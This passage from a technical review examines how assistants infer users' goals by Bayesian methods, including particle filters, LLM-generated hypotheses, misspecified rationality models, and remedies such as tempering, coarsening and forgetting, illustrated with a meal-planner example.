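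The supplement's figures also contain what looks like premature collapse. On the imperfect paths in Intrusion Detection, SIPS gave the right goal an average probability of 0.80 at both the halfway and three-quarter marks, with a standard deviation of 0.41. Probabilities that average 0.80 can vary that much only if nearly all of them are close to 0 or 1. So the filter gave the right goal almost no weight in about one problem in five, and that share had not fallen by the three-quarter mark. The paths came from the same planner model that SIPS assumed, so exact inference would rarely give the right goal so little probability. Sampling is the likely cause, though we can't tell from the averages whether the filter had lost the goal or only the plans that fitted it.

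The paper doesn't test whether rejuvenation would have rescued those runs. According to the supplement, rejuvenation is necessary for highly imperfect and failed plans, but it is hard to tune and can slow the system down, so the authors left it out of the quantitative tests. The examples with rejuvenation use 30 particles per goal and a 25 per cent chance of choosing the goal move. In one of them, the agent seems to be heading for the yellow gem, then turns back for a second key, and SIPS switches its guess to the blue gem. Its estimates along that path correlated with people's at 0.99, against 0.80 for the baseline that was shown the paths. No comparison removes only rejuvenation, so the evidence for its benefit in SIPS is limited to the authors' report and a few worked examples.

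Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested SIPS's accuracy when it assumed the wrong planner, again at the three-quarter mark. In the gem world, accuracy was 0.73 when the model matched the agent. It fell to 0.53 for agents that gave up searching much sooner and to 0.58 for agents that followed the noisy-choice model. It rose to 0.90 for agents with a better sense of distance than SIPS assumed, because their behaviour was easier to read. In Block Words, accuracy dropped from 0.87 to 0.43 for agents that judged distance only by counting unmet conditions. The agents' erratic behaviour caused most of that drop, since SIPS reached only 0.37 even when it assumed the same rule. On paths from five human volunteers, SIPS scored 0.79 in the gem world and 0.73 in Block Words. These results are encouraging, but five people can't represent the range of ways people plan.

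### Hypotheses written in words

SIPS chooses from a list of goals that a programmer wrote. A chat assistant needs hypotheses such as "wants practical advice without a lecture", and nobody can list them all in advance. Several recent systems keep the particle filter's structure but use a language model to write, score and revise the hypotheses.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025) present a version called thought-tracing, which tracks what one character in a story believes or wants. A language model writes four hypotheses and updates each one as the story goes on. It weights each hypothesis by rating how likely the character's latest action would be if the hypothesis were true, on a six-step scale from "very likely (around 90%)" to "very unlikely (below 10%)". The system resamples the hypotheses when the effective sample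 size falls below 2. If the four resulting hypotheses share too many words, the system rejuvenates them by paraphrasing.

Paraphrasing is a weak remedy for lost goals. If all four hypotheses describe a user who wants cheap dinners, rewording one as "prefers affordable meals" lowers the word overlap enough to pass the variety check but adds no new goal. The study removed other parts of the system to see what they contributed, but it did not test the paraphrasing step this way.

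Thought-tracing improved answers to many questions about beliefs. On a set of reworded stories about false and true beliefs, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 59.5 to 76.0 per cent. But adding the traced thoughts made all four models tested less accurate on the goal questions in MMToM-QA, a benchmark about a person searching a home for an object. These questions are about what the person is looking for. Accuracy on them fell from 39.8 to 37.8 per cent for GPT-4o and from 42.9 to 27.6 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B. When the models also reasoned step by step over the traces, three of them scored higher than they had originally, while Llama recovered only to 35.7 per cent.

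Kim and colleagues traced many of the errors to bad proposals. When the searcher kept coming across an object and leaving it alone, the models proposed that object as the target. A person who sees an object several times and keeps searching almost certainly wants something else. Reweighting the hypotheses can't help if all four make the same mistake.

### HyperTrace

Shen, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *HyperTrace*, apply the approach to a user's preferences and take more care over variety. Their system learns from cases in which a user picks one of several candidate replies. It keeps five hypotheses about what the user wants and updates them in these steps:

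1. A gate decides whether the turn reveals any preference. In one dataset, it skipped 49 per cent of turns, many of them greetings or cases in which one reply was simply better.
2. A language model revises or replaces each hypothesis in the light of the new choice.
3. The model scores every candidate reply under each hypothesis. A fixed formula, the noisy-choice model with β = 1, turns the scores into the probability of the user's choice, and the system multiplies each weight by it.
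4. If the effective sample size is too low, the system resamples. It then groups hypotheses that are identical or have a similarity of at least 0.8, measured on numerical representations of their meaning.
5. It merges each group into one hypothesis and fills the free places with new ones along preference axes that the set doesn't yet cover.

An axis here is a dimension on which preferences can differ, such as length, tone or amount of detail. If three of the meal planner's five hypotheses were versions of "wants to save money", this procedure would keep one and might replace the other two with hypotheses about cooking time and salt. This fits the purpose of rejuvenation much better than paraphrasing does.

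HyperTrace also stores hypotheses between conversations. At the end of a session, it updates each stored weight to

(1 − α) × stored weight + α × session weight, where α = (1 − e⁻ⁿ) × √(1 − H)

Here n is the number of informative turns, and H measures how evenly the final weights are spread, from 0 when one hypothesis has all the weight to 1 when all hypotheses have equal weight. A session that ends undecided therefore leaves the stored weights unchanged. A new session starts by retrieving the five stored hypotheses closest to the user's opening message.

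Shen and colleagues tested HyperTrace with GPT-5 on records from 50 people in PRISM, a dataset of real users choosing between chatbot replies. After 20 turns, it predicted the user's next choice correctly 61.4 per cent of the time. The best competing method, which keeps a single running summary of up to ten points, reached 54.4 per cent. On 50 simulated users from PersonaMem-v2, the figures were 37.7 and 30.4 per cent. When the researchers withheld 80 per cent of the users' choices on PRISM, a cheaper version of HyperTrace still scored 55.7 per cent, compared with 45.8 per cent for the summary method.

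Removing parts of the system gave mixed results on PRISM. Response alignment measures how much closer the assistant's reply is to the one the user chose than to the nearest rejected one. The profile score rates, out of 5, how well the final description of the user matches the user's survey answers.

| Version | Accuracy after 20 turns | Response alignment | Profile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.614 | 0.074 | 4.19 |
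| No gate | 0.505 | 0.094 | 4.25 |
| Five hypotheses, no long-term store | 0.549 | 0.031 | 4.17 |
| No topic labels | 0.557 | −0.050 | 4.12 |
| No gradual merging into the store | 0.546 | 0.110 | 4.09 |

Removing any of the tested components lowered accuracy, but removing the gate or the gradual merging improved response alignment. Five weighted hypotheses without a long-term store scored 0.549, barely above the 0.544 of the rival's single summary, so keeping several hypotheses at once doesn't seem to explain much of HyperTrace's lead by itself.

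In one direct test of rejuvenation, on 28 of the PRISM users, Shen and colleagues replaced refilling along unused axes with rephrasing the merged hypothesis. Accuracy after turn 20 fell from 0.588 to 0.560. The starting point is lower than 0.614 because this test used the cheaper version of the system, which gives some of the work to a smaller model. A drop makes sense, since rephrasing adds no new goals. But the full sample averaged about 24 turns per user, so these accuracies probably rest on around a hundred predictions, and the difference is about three predictions. Both versions refilled the empty places, so the test can't show how much worse the system would do without rejuvenation.

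Making the hypotheses more varied may not help by itself. When five different language models each maintained one of the hypotheses, accuracy fell from 0.588 to 0.562 and the profile score also fell, although response alignment rose. In one PersonaMem-v2 case, the user had asked the assistant not to remember an interest in African literary classics. HyperTrace recorded the request correctly, but on the same turn it also wrote hypotheses that the user liked postcolonial literature. These extra hypotheses stayed in the final profile and reintroduced the interest.

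### Do prompted moves still target a posterior?

The Metropolis–Hastings guarantee depends on correcting for the probability of each proposal. To correct a move between two written hypotheses, the program needs the probability that the language model would turn the old text into the new one, and the probability of the reverse. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026), which uses similar moves to create training tasks, points out that asking for reversible edits doesn't make the two directions equally likely. For example, a model may readily change "wants cheap meals" to "wants cheap, low-salt meals" but seldom remove the added condition.

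*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) describes a system that keeps ten written hypotheses about the rule behind a set of labelled examples. The system works with models that don't reveal the probabilities of their text, so it can't compute the prior of a hypothesis or the correction. Instead, it decides whether to accept a revision by comparing only how well the old and new hypotheses fit a batch of data. Zhang, Lian and Li acknowledge that this method targets the posterior only approximately.

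How close the simplified rule comes to the exact one depends on what the language model sees before it proposes goals. If it doesn't see the history and proposes each goal in proportion to its prior probability, the missing prior and the missing correction cancel, and the simplified rule is exact. But most proposals will be irrelevant. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (2024) warns that a model without access to the data will make many such proposals, so few are accepted and sampling is slow.

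Suppose the model is given the history and proposes each goal with its posterior probability, regardless of the particle's current goal. The exact rule would accept every proposal. The simplified rule tests each proposal against the history again, so the evidence counts twice. In the meal planner, each cheap dinner would then cut the odds of low-salt by a factor of nine instead of three. After five dinners, the odds against it would be 295,245 to 1 instead of the correct 1,215 to 1, so the step would worsen the collapse it was meant to prevent.

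Accepting everything the informed model proposes avoids the double counting, but the result is then only as good as the model's judgment. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* warns that such a procedure may not converge to a valid posterior, and its algorithm for finding the concepts behind a classification keeps the correction term.

A partial solution is to use a simpler proposal. *Doing Experiments and Revising Rules with Natural Language and Probabilistic Reasoning* (2024) uses a language model to generate variants of hypotheses that fit badly, filters out poor variants, and gives each hypothesis on the resulting list the same chance of being proposed. If the list is generated without randomness, a program can compute the proposal probability from the list's length.

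In practice, the simplified test still seems better than none. On a task whose hidden rule was whether four numbers had an even sum, accuracy fell from 97.2 to 75.0 per cent when Zhang and colleagues accepted every revision. But each figure averages only three runs, and the results vary a lot. With ten hypotheses and the test in place, the same method scored 90.6 per cent in the main results and 76 per cent in a separate comparison of sample sizes.

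Thought-tracing and HyperTrace don't apply an accept-or-reject test to their new hypotheses. Both have the structure of a particle filter, but no calculation shows which posterior their weights approximate. HyperTrace's weights can rank its five hypotheses, and repeated scoring by GPT-5 gave similar results, which suggests that the scoring is consistent but not that a hypothesis with a weight of 0.3 is right 30 per cent of the time. An assistant that used such weights to decide whether to ask about a low-salt diet could make a poor choice.

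### Costs and poor proposals

An exact move takes more computation as the history grows, because a newly proposed goal has no running total and the planner must score it on every past choice. Over a year of dinners, a plain filter with 20 particles makes 7,300 likelihood calculations. Attempting a move for every particle after each dinner adds about 1.3 million. The added calculations take about a second if each takes a microsecond. If each calculation is a one-second language-model call, the total is about 15 days of computing, compared with two hours for the plain filter.

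The planner can reduce this computation by storing counts of each type of dinner instead of replaying the year, if the likelihoods depend only on the type. SIPS reduces it by rejuvenating only after resampling. Zhang and colleagues have a version of their system that reweights and resamples hypotheses, and it scores them on only the 40 most recent data points. HyperTrace includes at most three recent turns in its prompts. Using only recent data keeps the computation from growing with the history, but it removes older evidence that might have supported a discarded goal, so a few recent choices can bring back or eliminate a hypothesis.

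Even moves that take little compute achieve little if the proposals are bad. In *WorldLLM* (2025), a language model proposes theories about how a simulated world works, and a Metropolis rule determines which to keep. The share kept fell from about 20 per cent at the start to 2 per cent. At 2 per cent, a set of five hypotheses has about a one-in-ten chance of changing at all in a round. Weak proposals were probably part of the reason for the low rate, because preliminary tests with a larger model as the proposer gave higher rates. But a low rate can also be a good sign, because a theory that already fits well is hard to improve on.

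The goal move in SIPS has a similar weakness. It draws a complete new plan without using the agent's past actions, yet the plan must match them. If a plan for the right goal has an even chance of matching at each of ten decision points, only about one in a thousand will match at all ten. The replanning move avoids this problem, but it can't change the goal. A later system from the same group proposes new goals at every observation instead of waiting for resampling.

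### Reinvigoration in planning under uncertainty

Robotics and game-playing research uses a looser method for the same problem. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an agent must plan without seeing the full state of the world. Silver and Veness (2010), in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs*, represent what the agent knows by a set of unweighted particles, each a complete guess at the state. After every real action, their planner refills the set by repeatedly picking a particle at random and simulating the action from that state. It keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. After many steps, few or no particles may fit what the agent has seen, a problem Silver and Veness call particle deprivation.

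Silver and Veness's remedy, reinvigoration, adds altered copies of existing particles after each step, one for every sixteen simulations the planner runs. In the game Battleship, a new particle might swap two ships of different sizes, replace a large ship with two small ones, or move up to four ships, and the planner keeps it if the layout is legal. The real ships never move during the game, so inferring their positions poses the same difficulty as inferring a fixed goal, and Silver and Veness call reinvigoration particularly important in this game. Battleship has about 10¹⁸ possible states, and their planner sank all the ships more than 50 moves sooner than random play. But they report no run without reinvigoration, so how much it contributed is unknown.

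In their version of Pac-Man, the planner moves one or two ghosts to random places and keeps the new particle if it agrees with the latest observation, without checking earlier ones. This is reasonable for ghosts because they move all the time. For a fixed goal, the same shortcut would restore the low-salt hypothesis after a single low-salt dinner, without weighing the five cheap dinners against it. An assistant might accept that bias if it uses the restored hypothesis only to decide whether to ask a question, but the hypothesis would be a poor basis for changing the whole menu.

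## Overconfident updates and how tempering weakens them

Rejuvenation and extra particles only bring a planner closer to its own posterior, which can be wrong. Even exact inference leads to premature collapse if the likelihoods don't match how the person chooses.

### Assuming that people choose too carefully

Suppose a user picks one of two dinners, and the planner starts out thinking the user is equally likely to want a cheap meal or a low-salt one. The cheap dinner is worth one unit more than the other under the cheap goal and one unit less under the low-salt goal. If the user picks the cheap dinner, the noisy-choice formula gives odds of e^β to 1 in favour of the cheap goal, which is 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 20 to 1 at β = 3. If the user's real β is 1 and the planner assumes 3, the planner treats each choice as if it were three independent choices.

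A user with the low-salt goal and a β of 1 still picks the cheap dinner 27 per cent of the time, so the first two choices are both cheap about 7 per cent of the time. With the correct β of 1, the odds against the low-salt goal after those two choices are 7 to 1. With β = 3, the planner calculates them as 403 to 1. Later choices will usually correct this, since the user picks the low-salt dinner 73 per cent of the time, and the planner eventually favours the right goal at either value of β. Until then, it acts as if the low-salt goal were impossible.

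*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* shows the same problem without any sampling error, because its simulations used exact Bayesian inference over 1,000 candidate reward functions (numerical descriptions of what a person wants). When the simulated person made a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward fell exponentially as the assumed β rose. Setting β too low did much less harm, so the paper recommends erring on the low side.

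The researchers also estimated β by giving each person a known goal and recording how well they pursued it. In simulations, the estimate helped with people who were short-sighted or cared mostly about the most intense moment of an experience, but not with optimists, who overrated the chance of good outcomes. In a test with seven real people, it helped when they had to steer across a slippery grid, but made little difference when they compared two routes, because they did that almost perfectly. However, an assistant can seldom ask its users to pretend to want something. A low estimate of β can also mean that no goal on the list fits.

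### Habits, moods and menus

Even with the right β, the noisy-choice model treats each mistake as independent of earlier ones. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who walks to work by route A four days running, although route B is shorter. The noisy-choice model still predicts route B for the fifth day with high confidence. Laidlaw and Dragan assume instead that people choose a whole policy, meaning a rule for what to do in every situation:

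P(policy) ∝ exp(β × expected value of the policy)

Four days on route A are then good evidence of a policy that includes route A, so the model predicts route A for the fifth day.

In that example the goal is known, and only the prediction gets worse. When the goal is unknown, a habit leads the model to over-count evidence, as with the five cheap dinners from one shopping trip. A mood can do this too, as when a user worried about money picks cheap dinners for a week.

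Laidlaw and Dragan tested their policy model on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. In all three kitchens, the noisy-choice model predicted the players' actions no better than random guessing. The policy model did nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other human games, and it adapted to each player in under three minutes. These results are good evidence that people depart from the best choice in consistent ways, at least in this game. They don't yet show that the policy model infers goals better, because the researchers gave the models the goal and left inferring it for future work.

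An assistant can also produce misleading evidence by limiting what the user can choose. Researchers call a mistake about the available options "choice set misspecification", as in the title of *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021). A meal planner's mistake can reinforce itself because the planner decides which dinners to offer. Once it favors the hypothesis that the user wants cheap dinners, it offers more of them, and the user picks more of them.

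At β = 1, a cheap choice from a menu of one cheap and one low-salt dinner favours the cheap goal by 2.7 to 1. If the menu has four cheap dinners and one low-salt dinner, a cheap choice favours the cheap goal by only 1.5 to 1, because even a user with the low-salt goal would pick one of the four cheap dinners 60 per cent of the time. If the planner scores five choices from the second menu as though they came from the first, it multiplies the odds in favour of the cheap goal by 148 instead of about 9. To avoid this, the planner can save each menu in its evidence log and calculate the likelihoods over the dinners it actually offered.

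### Where the posterior ends up

When every hypothesis predicts the person's behaviour imperfectly, the posterior tends towards the one whose predictions come closest. The measure of closeness is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, this time between the person's actual behaviour and a hypothesis's predictions:

D = Σ actual frequency × log(actual frequency ÷ predicted frequency)

Suppose a user wants low-salt meals, and half of the dinners they choose happen to be cheap. The planner records only whether each dinner is cheap and uses the same likelihoods as before.

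| Goal hypothesis | Predicted share of cheap dinners | Actual share | Divergence D |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.020 |
| quick | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.087 |
| low-salt (the true goal) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.223 |

The goal of eating cheaply fits the user's choices most closely, so the planner settles on it. After 20 dinners, ten of them cheap, the odds against the low-salt goal are 288 to 1, and after 50 they are about 126,000 to 1. The planner had the right goal, low-salt, on its list, counted each dinner once, and did no sampling. Its only error was to expect people who want less salt to buy fewer cheap dinners than this user did.

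The general result goes back to Berk (1966), who showed in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses as evidence accumulates. Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024), in *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, restate the result for a finite list of hypotheses, where the set contains those with the smallest divergence. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, prove a similar result for much richer models and give conditions that determine how fast the posterior concentrates.

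If Berk's set contains more than one hypothesis, the posterior may never settle. Suppose one goal predicts 75 per cent cheap dinners, another predicts 25 per cent, and the user picks a cheap one half the time. Neither goal is closer to the truth, yet if they start with equal weight, there is a 62 per cent chance that after 100 dinners the planner favours one of them by at least 729 to 1. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) documents such overconfidence in prominent studies in macroeconomics and neuroscience, where nearly all the probability went to one model even though other measures of fit showed no large differences.

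With a large set of hypotheses, the posterior may not even favour the one closest to the truth. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, generated data around a flat line. About half the points lay exactly on the line and the rest had random noise, but every candidate model assumed equal noise everywhere. The flat line was among the candidates, had substantial prior weight and was the closest to the truth. Yet as the data grew, the posterior moved to more and more complicated models that predicted poorly. In a related test with a single large model, the posterior eventually recovered, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model. This happens because a blend of several wrong models can assign the data a higher probability than the best single model does.

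This shouldn't happen to a planner with three fixed goals and independent choices, because in the long run the planner settles on the closest goal, provided that no other goal is equally close. It is a bigger concern for assistants that write their own hypotheses and can keep adding conditions, such as "cheap meals, except on Fridays or when friends visit". Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether similar failures occur in real-world data.

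More evidence can also make estimates worse when the quantity being estimated changes over time. *An Operator-Theoretic Analysis of Nonlinear Filtering under Model Misspecification* (2026) compares exact inference under a wrong model with exact inference under the right one, so the difference between them includes no sampling error. Each prediction step can add a new error, and an observation can then push the two answers further apart on average, even in simple examples with one variable and bell-shaped noise.

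### How accurate the model of the person has to be

No model of human choice is perfect, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred goal. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result.

The discouraging result applies when actions vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any set of observed actions, Hong and colleagues can construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, but whose true reward is very far from the inferred one. They do this by changing the person's behaviour only at the exact actions in the data. They consider this unlikely in practice, because a real person would have to be biased towards precisely the actions the researcher happened to record.

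The encouraging result needs an assumption called strong log-concavity. Roughly, it means that raising the reward for something never makes the person less inclined to choose it. If someone already prefers chocolate to vanilla, for instance, making chocolate better shouldn't make them switch to vanilla. Under this assumption,

expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average divergence between the person's choices and the model's predictions

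where c measures how sharply the likelihood peaks around its best value. Halving the model's divergence therefore halves the limit on the error. The assumption can fail even in simple navigation problems, and Hong and colleagues warn that someone who relies on the bound in such a case could get a very bad inference without knowing it.

Their experiments fit the encouraging result. In grid worlds, simulated people either underestimated how often they would slip or cared too little about later rewards, and the error in the inferred reward grew gradually with the size of the bias. They also recorded ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and trained a policy to imitate them. The players often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. As the researchers moved the assumed model of the player from near-perfect play towards the imitation policy, the inferred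 position of the landing pad became more accurate.

However, these results are about the best single estimate and give little information about confidence. An estimate can be nearly right while the posterior around it is far too narrow. A short list of goals can also turn a modest error into a complete one, because the planner has to pick either "cheap" or "low-salt" and can't be only slightly wrong.

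*Human irrationality* (2021) is less reassuring about larger errors. In random decision problems and a driving simulation, wrongly assuming that people choose noisily impaired inference much more than the irrationality itself did. In one example, a person plans at most four steps ahead, so they consider a reward at the bottom of a grid but not one at the top. A robot that assumes they considered both concludes that the bottom reward is at least nearly as good as the top one.

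One remedy is to infer a person's limits as the interaction goes on. Zhu, Katt and Kaski do this for memory in *More Than Irrational*. Their simulated users look at an object in one room, then walk to the end of a corridor and turn towards a matching object. At every step, a user may forget what they saw. Users who forget easily sometimes walk back to check, and a model that assumes perfect memory could mistake this for a change of goal.

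The method keeps a weight for each possible rate of forgetting. For each rate, it simulates what the user might currently remember, then updates the weight according to how probable those memories make the user's latest move. The average error in the estimated rate fell by 90 per cent within 45 steps, and after 100 steps it was 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, all the users were simulated and forgot in exactly the way the method assumes. The method was also given their goals, so the tests don't show whether it could infer a person's memory and goal at the same time.

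### Tempering

When the planner can't correct its model of the person, it can give each observation less influence. Tempering raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

At η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and at η = 0 the planner's beliefs never change. At η = 0.25, four dinners count as much as one does under Bayes' rule. After five cheap dinners, the odds against low-salt are about 20 to 1 instead of 1,215 to 1, and its weight is 0.037 instead of 0.0008. If the user bought all five on one shopping trip, η = 0.2 would be exactly right and would leave low-salt at 0.045.

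In the example with two dinners, setting η = 1/3 exactly corrects for assuming β = 3 when the user's β is 1. But tempering is equivalent to lowering β only when the sum over options in the noisy-choice formula is the same under every goal. Otherwise, lowering β assumes that the person makes more mistakes, while tempering assumes that their choices contain fewer separate decisions.

Tempering also makes rejuvenation more effective. If all 20 particles hold the cheap goal after five cheap dinners, one round of rejuvenation moves at η = 0.25 brings back the low-salt goal about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent without tempering.

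A fixed η can't change which hypothesis is closest to the person's behaviour, so it only delays the collapse. For the user who chooses cheap dinners half the time, tempering lowers the odds against low-salt after 20 dinners from 288 to 1 to about 14 to 1, but the odds still reach 126,000 to 1 after 200 dinners instead of 50. Tempering helps more when the evidence is evenly balanced. In the example with two equally wrong goals, the chance that the odds exceed 100 to 1 after 100 dinners falls from 62 to 9 per cent.

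Samplers use the same formula for a different purpose. When a posterior has several separate peaks, a sampler can get stuck on one of them. Raising the likelihood to a power η below 1 flattens the peaks, so the sampler can move between them more easily. The flattened versions only help the sampler explore the ordinary posterior, where η = 1, so they don't correct any overconfidence in it. To make an assistant less certain, η has to stay below 1 in the final posterior.

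### Choosing the power

Grünwald and van Ommen propose an algorithm called SafeBayes that chooses η from the data:

1. List some candidate values, such as 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125.
2. For each value, go through the history in order. Before each observation, calculate the tempered posterior from the earlier observations.
3. Draw a hypothesis from that posterior and score how badly it predicts the next observation, using minus the log of the probability it gives. The algorithm calculates the average score over all possible draws.
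4. Add up the scores and choose the value of η with the lowest total.

Ordinary Bayesian model selection would choose η by scoring the hypotheses' blended predictions. This tends to give an η close to 1, because a blend of bad hypotheses can predict well. SafeBayes scores the hypotheses one at a time, so their individual errors count. In one regression test with 100 data points, it chose η ≈ 0.4 and avoided most of the damage. Across the experiments, it did much better than standard Bayes when the model was wrong and hardly worse when it was right.

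However, SafeBayes does not suit the meal planner's problem well. In a run of five cheap dinners from one shopping trip, the cheap hypothesis predicts every next dinner best. A larger η puts more weight on that hypothesis and scores better, so SafeBayes selects η = 1. It would detect the problem only if the history also included times when the habit did not hold. SafeBayes also selects η for predictive accuracy, and a wrong goal can predict well, as the cheap hypothesis does for the user who wants less salt.

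Miller and Dunson (2015), in *Robust Bayesian Inference via Coarsening*, choose the power from an estimate of how wrong the model might be. Standard inference asks how probable the exact data are under each hypothesis. The coarsened posterior asks how probable it is that a hypothesis would produce data close to what was observed, with closeness again measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the size of the allowed gap is uncertain and averages 1/α, the result is approximately a tempered posterior with

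η = 1 ÷ (1 + n/α)

where n is the number of observations. The power shrinks as the history grows, so n observations count as n ÷ (1 + n/α), which never exceeds α.

Miller and Dunson illustrate this with a fair coin whose recorded results are slightly corrupted, so that heads appears 51 per cent of the time. With enough data, standard inference places nearly all the probability on the coin being unfair. With a tolerance of about two percentage points, which corresponds to α = 1,250, the coarsened posterior continues to favour a fair coin no matter how much data is collected. When heads appears 56 per cent of the time, the coarsened posterior correctly rejects the fair coin.

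For the user whose dinners are half cheap, the divergence for low-salt was 0.223, which suggests an α of about 4.5. With α = 5, the weight of low-salt levels off at about 4 per cent however long the pattern continues. The planner still favours the wrong goal, but low-salt keeps enough weight to make asking about salt worthwhile.

A similar formula applies to correlated measurements. When n measurements all have the same correlation ρ with one another, their average is as precise as that of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.2, five measurements count as 2.8, fifty count as 4.6, and no number of measurements counts as more than five. A shrinking power therefore suits a lasting habit that affects every dinner. When observations come in separate batches, such as weekly shopping trips, each new batch adds evidence, so a fixed power is suitable.

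Both methods have a drawback when the model is better than expected. Miller and Dunson note that the coarsened posterior can then be less certain than it should be. An assistant using it might ask needless questions. The tests also come from ordinary statistics, mainly regression, mixture models and time series, so they are only indirect evidence about inferring human goals.

Bervoets and colleagues study another cautious rule, which moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer:

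new weights = (1 − γ) × old weights + γ × weights after Bayes' rule

If γ shrinks towards zero slowly enough, for example as 1/n, the agent's predictions converge to the best mixture of its hypotheses, while standard Bayesian updating converges to the best single hypothesis. Converging to a mixture could help when a person has several goals and alternates between them. But good predictions don't guarantee that the agent has found the right goal. For the user whose dinners are half cheap, a mixture of 75 per cent cheap and 25 per cent low-salt predicts perfectly, but so does a mixture of two thirds cheap and one third quick, which leaves out low-salt.

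### Tempering doesn't speed up recovery

Tempering makes a planner less certain but slower to switch hypotheses. Suppose again that each contrary dinner is three times as probable under low-salt as under cheap. After five cheap dinners, a planner using plain Bayes needs seven contrary dinners to favor low-salt, five to cancel the old evidence and two to overcome the initial preference for cheap. Tempering weakens old and new evidence equally, so it still takes five dinners to cancel five. It doesn't weaken the initial preference, so at η = 0.25 overcoming that preference takes six more dinners instead of two.

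Forgetting gives old evidence less weight than new evidence. One simple version multiplies the influence of every past dinner by 0.8 each time a new one arrives:

posterior ∝ prior × (latest likelihood) × (previous likelihood)^0.8 × (the one before)^0.64 × …

This is tempering with a different power for each observation. Miller and Dunson mention discounting historical data as one existing use of such powers. A prior that allows the goal to switch has a similar effect.

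The table compares the methods. It shows the odds against low-salt relative to cheap, and the last column in each pair of columns gives the number of contrary dinners before low-salt overtakes cheap.

| Method | Odds after 5 cheap dinners | Contrary dinners needed | Odds after 50 cheap dinners | Contrary dinners needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Bayes | 1,215 to 1 | 7 | 3.6 × 10²⁴ to 1 | 52 |
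| Tempering, η = 0.25 | 20 to 1 | 11 | 4.6 million to 1 | 56 |
| Coarsening, α = 5 | 78 to 1 | 12 | 737 to 1 | 94 |
| Forgetting, 0.8 per dinner | 201 to 1 | 4 | 1,215 to 1 | 5 |

Coarsening with α = 5 and forgetting at 0.8 both limit the evidence to five dinners' worth, but forgetting recovers much faster. Coarsening gives every dinner equal influence and shrinks that influence as the history grows, so the contrary dinners have to outnumber the cheap ones by a wide margin. With forgetting, the cheap dinners lose influence as the contrary ones arrive, so overturning a year of cheap dinners takes no longer than overturning fifty of them.

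Forgetting achieves this by discarding evidence, including sound evidence. Suppose someone who wants cheap meals cooks fifty cheap dinners, then five low-salt ones for a visiting parent. Those five dinners are enough to put low-salt ahead. Forgetting also prevents the planner from learning weak preferences. If every dinner favours one goal over another by only 1.2 to 1, fifty independent dinners should multiply the odds by about 9,000. With a forgetting factor of 0.8 per dinner, they never multiply the odds by more than 2.5, however long the user keeps choosing the same way.

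Forgetting also doesn't prevent overconfidence in the meantime. After fifty cheap dinners, the odds against the low-salt goal are as high with forgetting as they are after five under plain Bayes. A particle filter with 20 particles would probably have no copies of that goal left, and forgetting old evidence doesn't restore it.

A planner can combine tempering with forgetting, but the two settings have to be chosen together. With η = 0.25 and forgetting at 0.8, contrary dinners can shift the odds by a factor of at most 3.9. The initial odds were 5 to 1 in favour of cheap, so low-salt could never become more probable than cheap, even if the user picked only contrary dinners for years. With slower forgetting, at 0.95 per dinner, low-salt becomes more probable after 11 contrary dinners if they follow five cheap ones, and after 20 if they follow fifty.

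## When the person's goal is missing from the list

Tempering and forgetting change how much each observation counts, but they can't add a goal that the planner never listed. Such a goal has a prior of zero, which Bayes' rule can't raise. Rejuvenation can't add it either, because the acceptance probability of a Metropolis–Hastings move is multiplied by the proposed goal's prior and is therefore zero. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised giving a prior of zero or one only to statements that are logically false or true, which he called Cromwell's rule. Nobody can follow this rule with a plain list of goals, because the list can't include everything a person might want.

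### How confidence grows in a wrong goal

Suppose the planner lists only two goals, cheap and quick, with priors of 0.56 and 0.44, and every menu has one cheap, one quick and one low-salt dinner. A user with the cheap goal would pick the low-salt dinner 20 per cent of the time, and a user with the quick goal 10 per cent. The real user wants less salt and picks the low-salt dinner ten times in a row. The table compares this planner with one that also lists low-salt, at the usual prior of 0.10.

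| Low-salt dinners so far | Weight of cheap, low-salt missing | Weight of cheap, low-salt listed | Chance of this run if the goal is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 1 in 5 |
| 5 | 0.976 | 0.02 | 1 in 3,125 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.0001 | 1 in 10 million |

The planner whose list omits the low-salt goal becomes almost certain that the user wants cheap meals, although the user hasn't picked any. Every low-salt dinner is surprising under both listed goals, cheap and quick, but twice as surprising under quick. Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the listed goals, so the result shows how well each goal fits relative to the other but not how badly both fit. The last column shows what the planner would need to check to notice the problem.

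### Situational confidence

Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use the rationality parameter β to measure this misfit. Their robot infers β together with the person's objective θ, a set of weights on features of a movement, such as how far a cup is from the table. For a movement x with feature values Φ(x),

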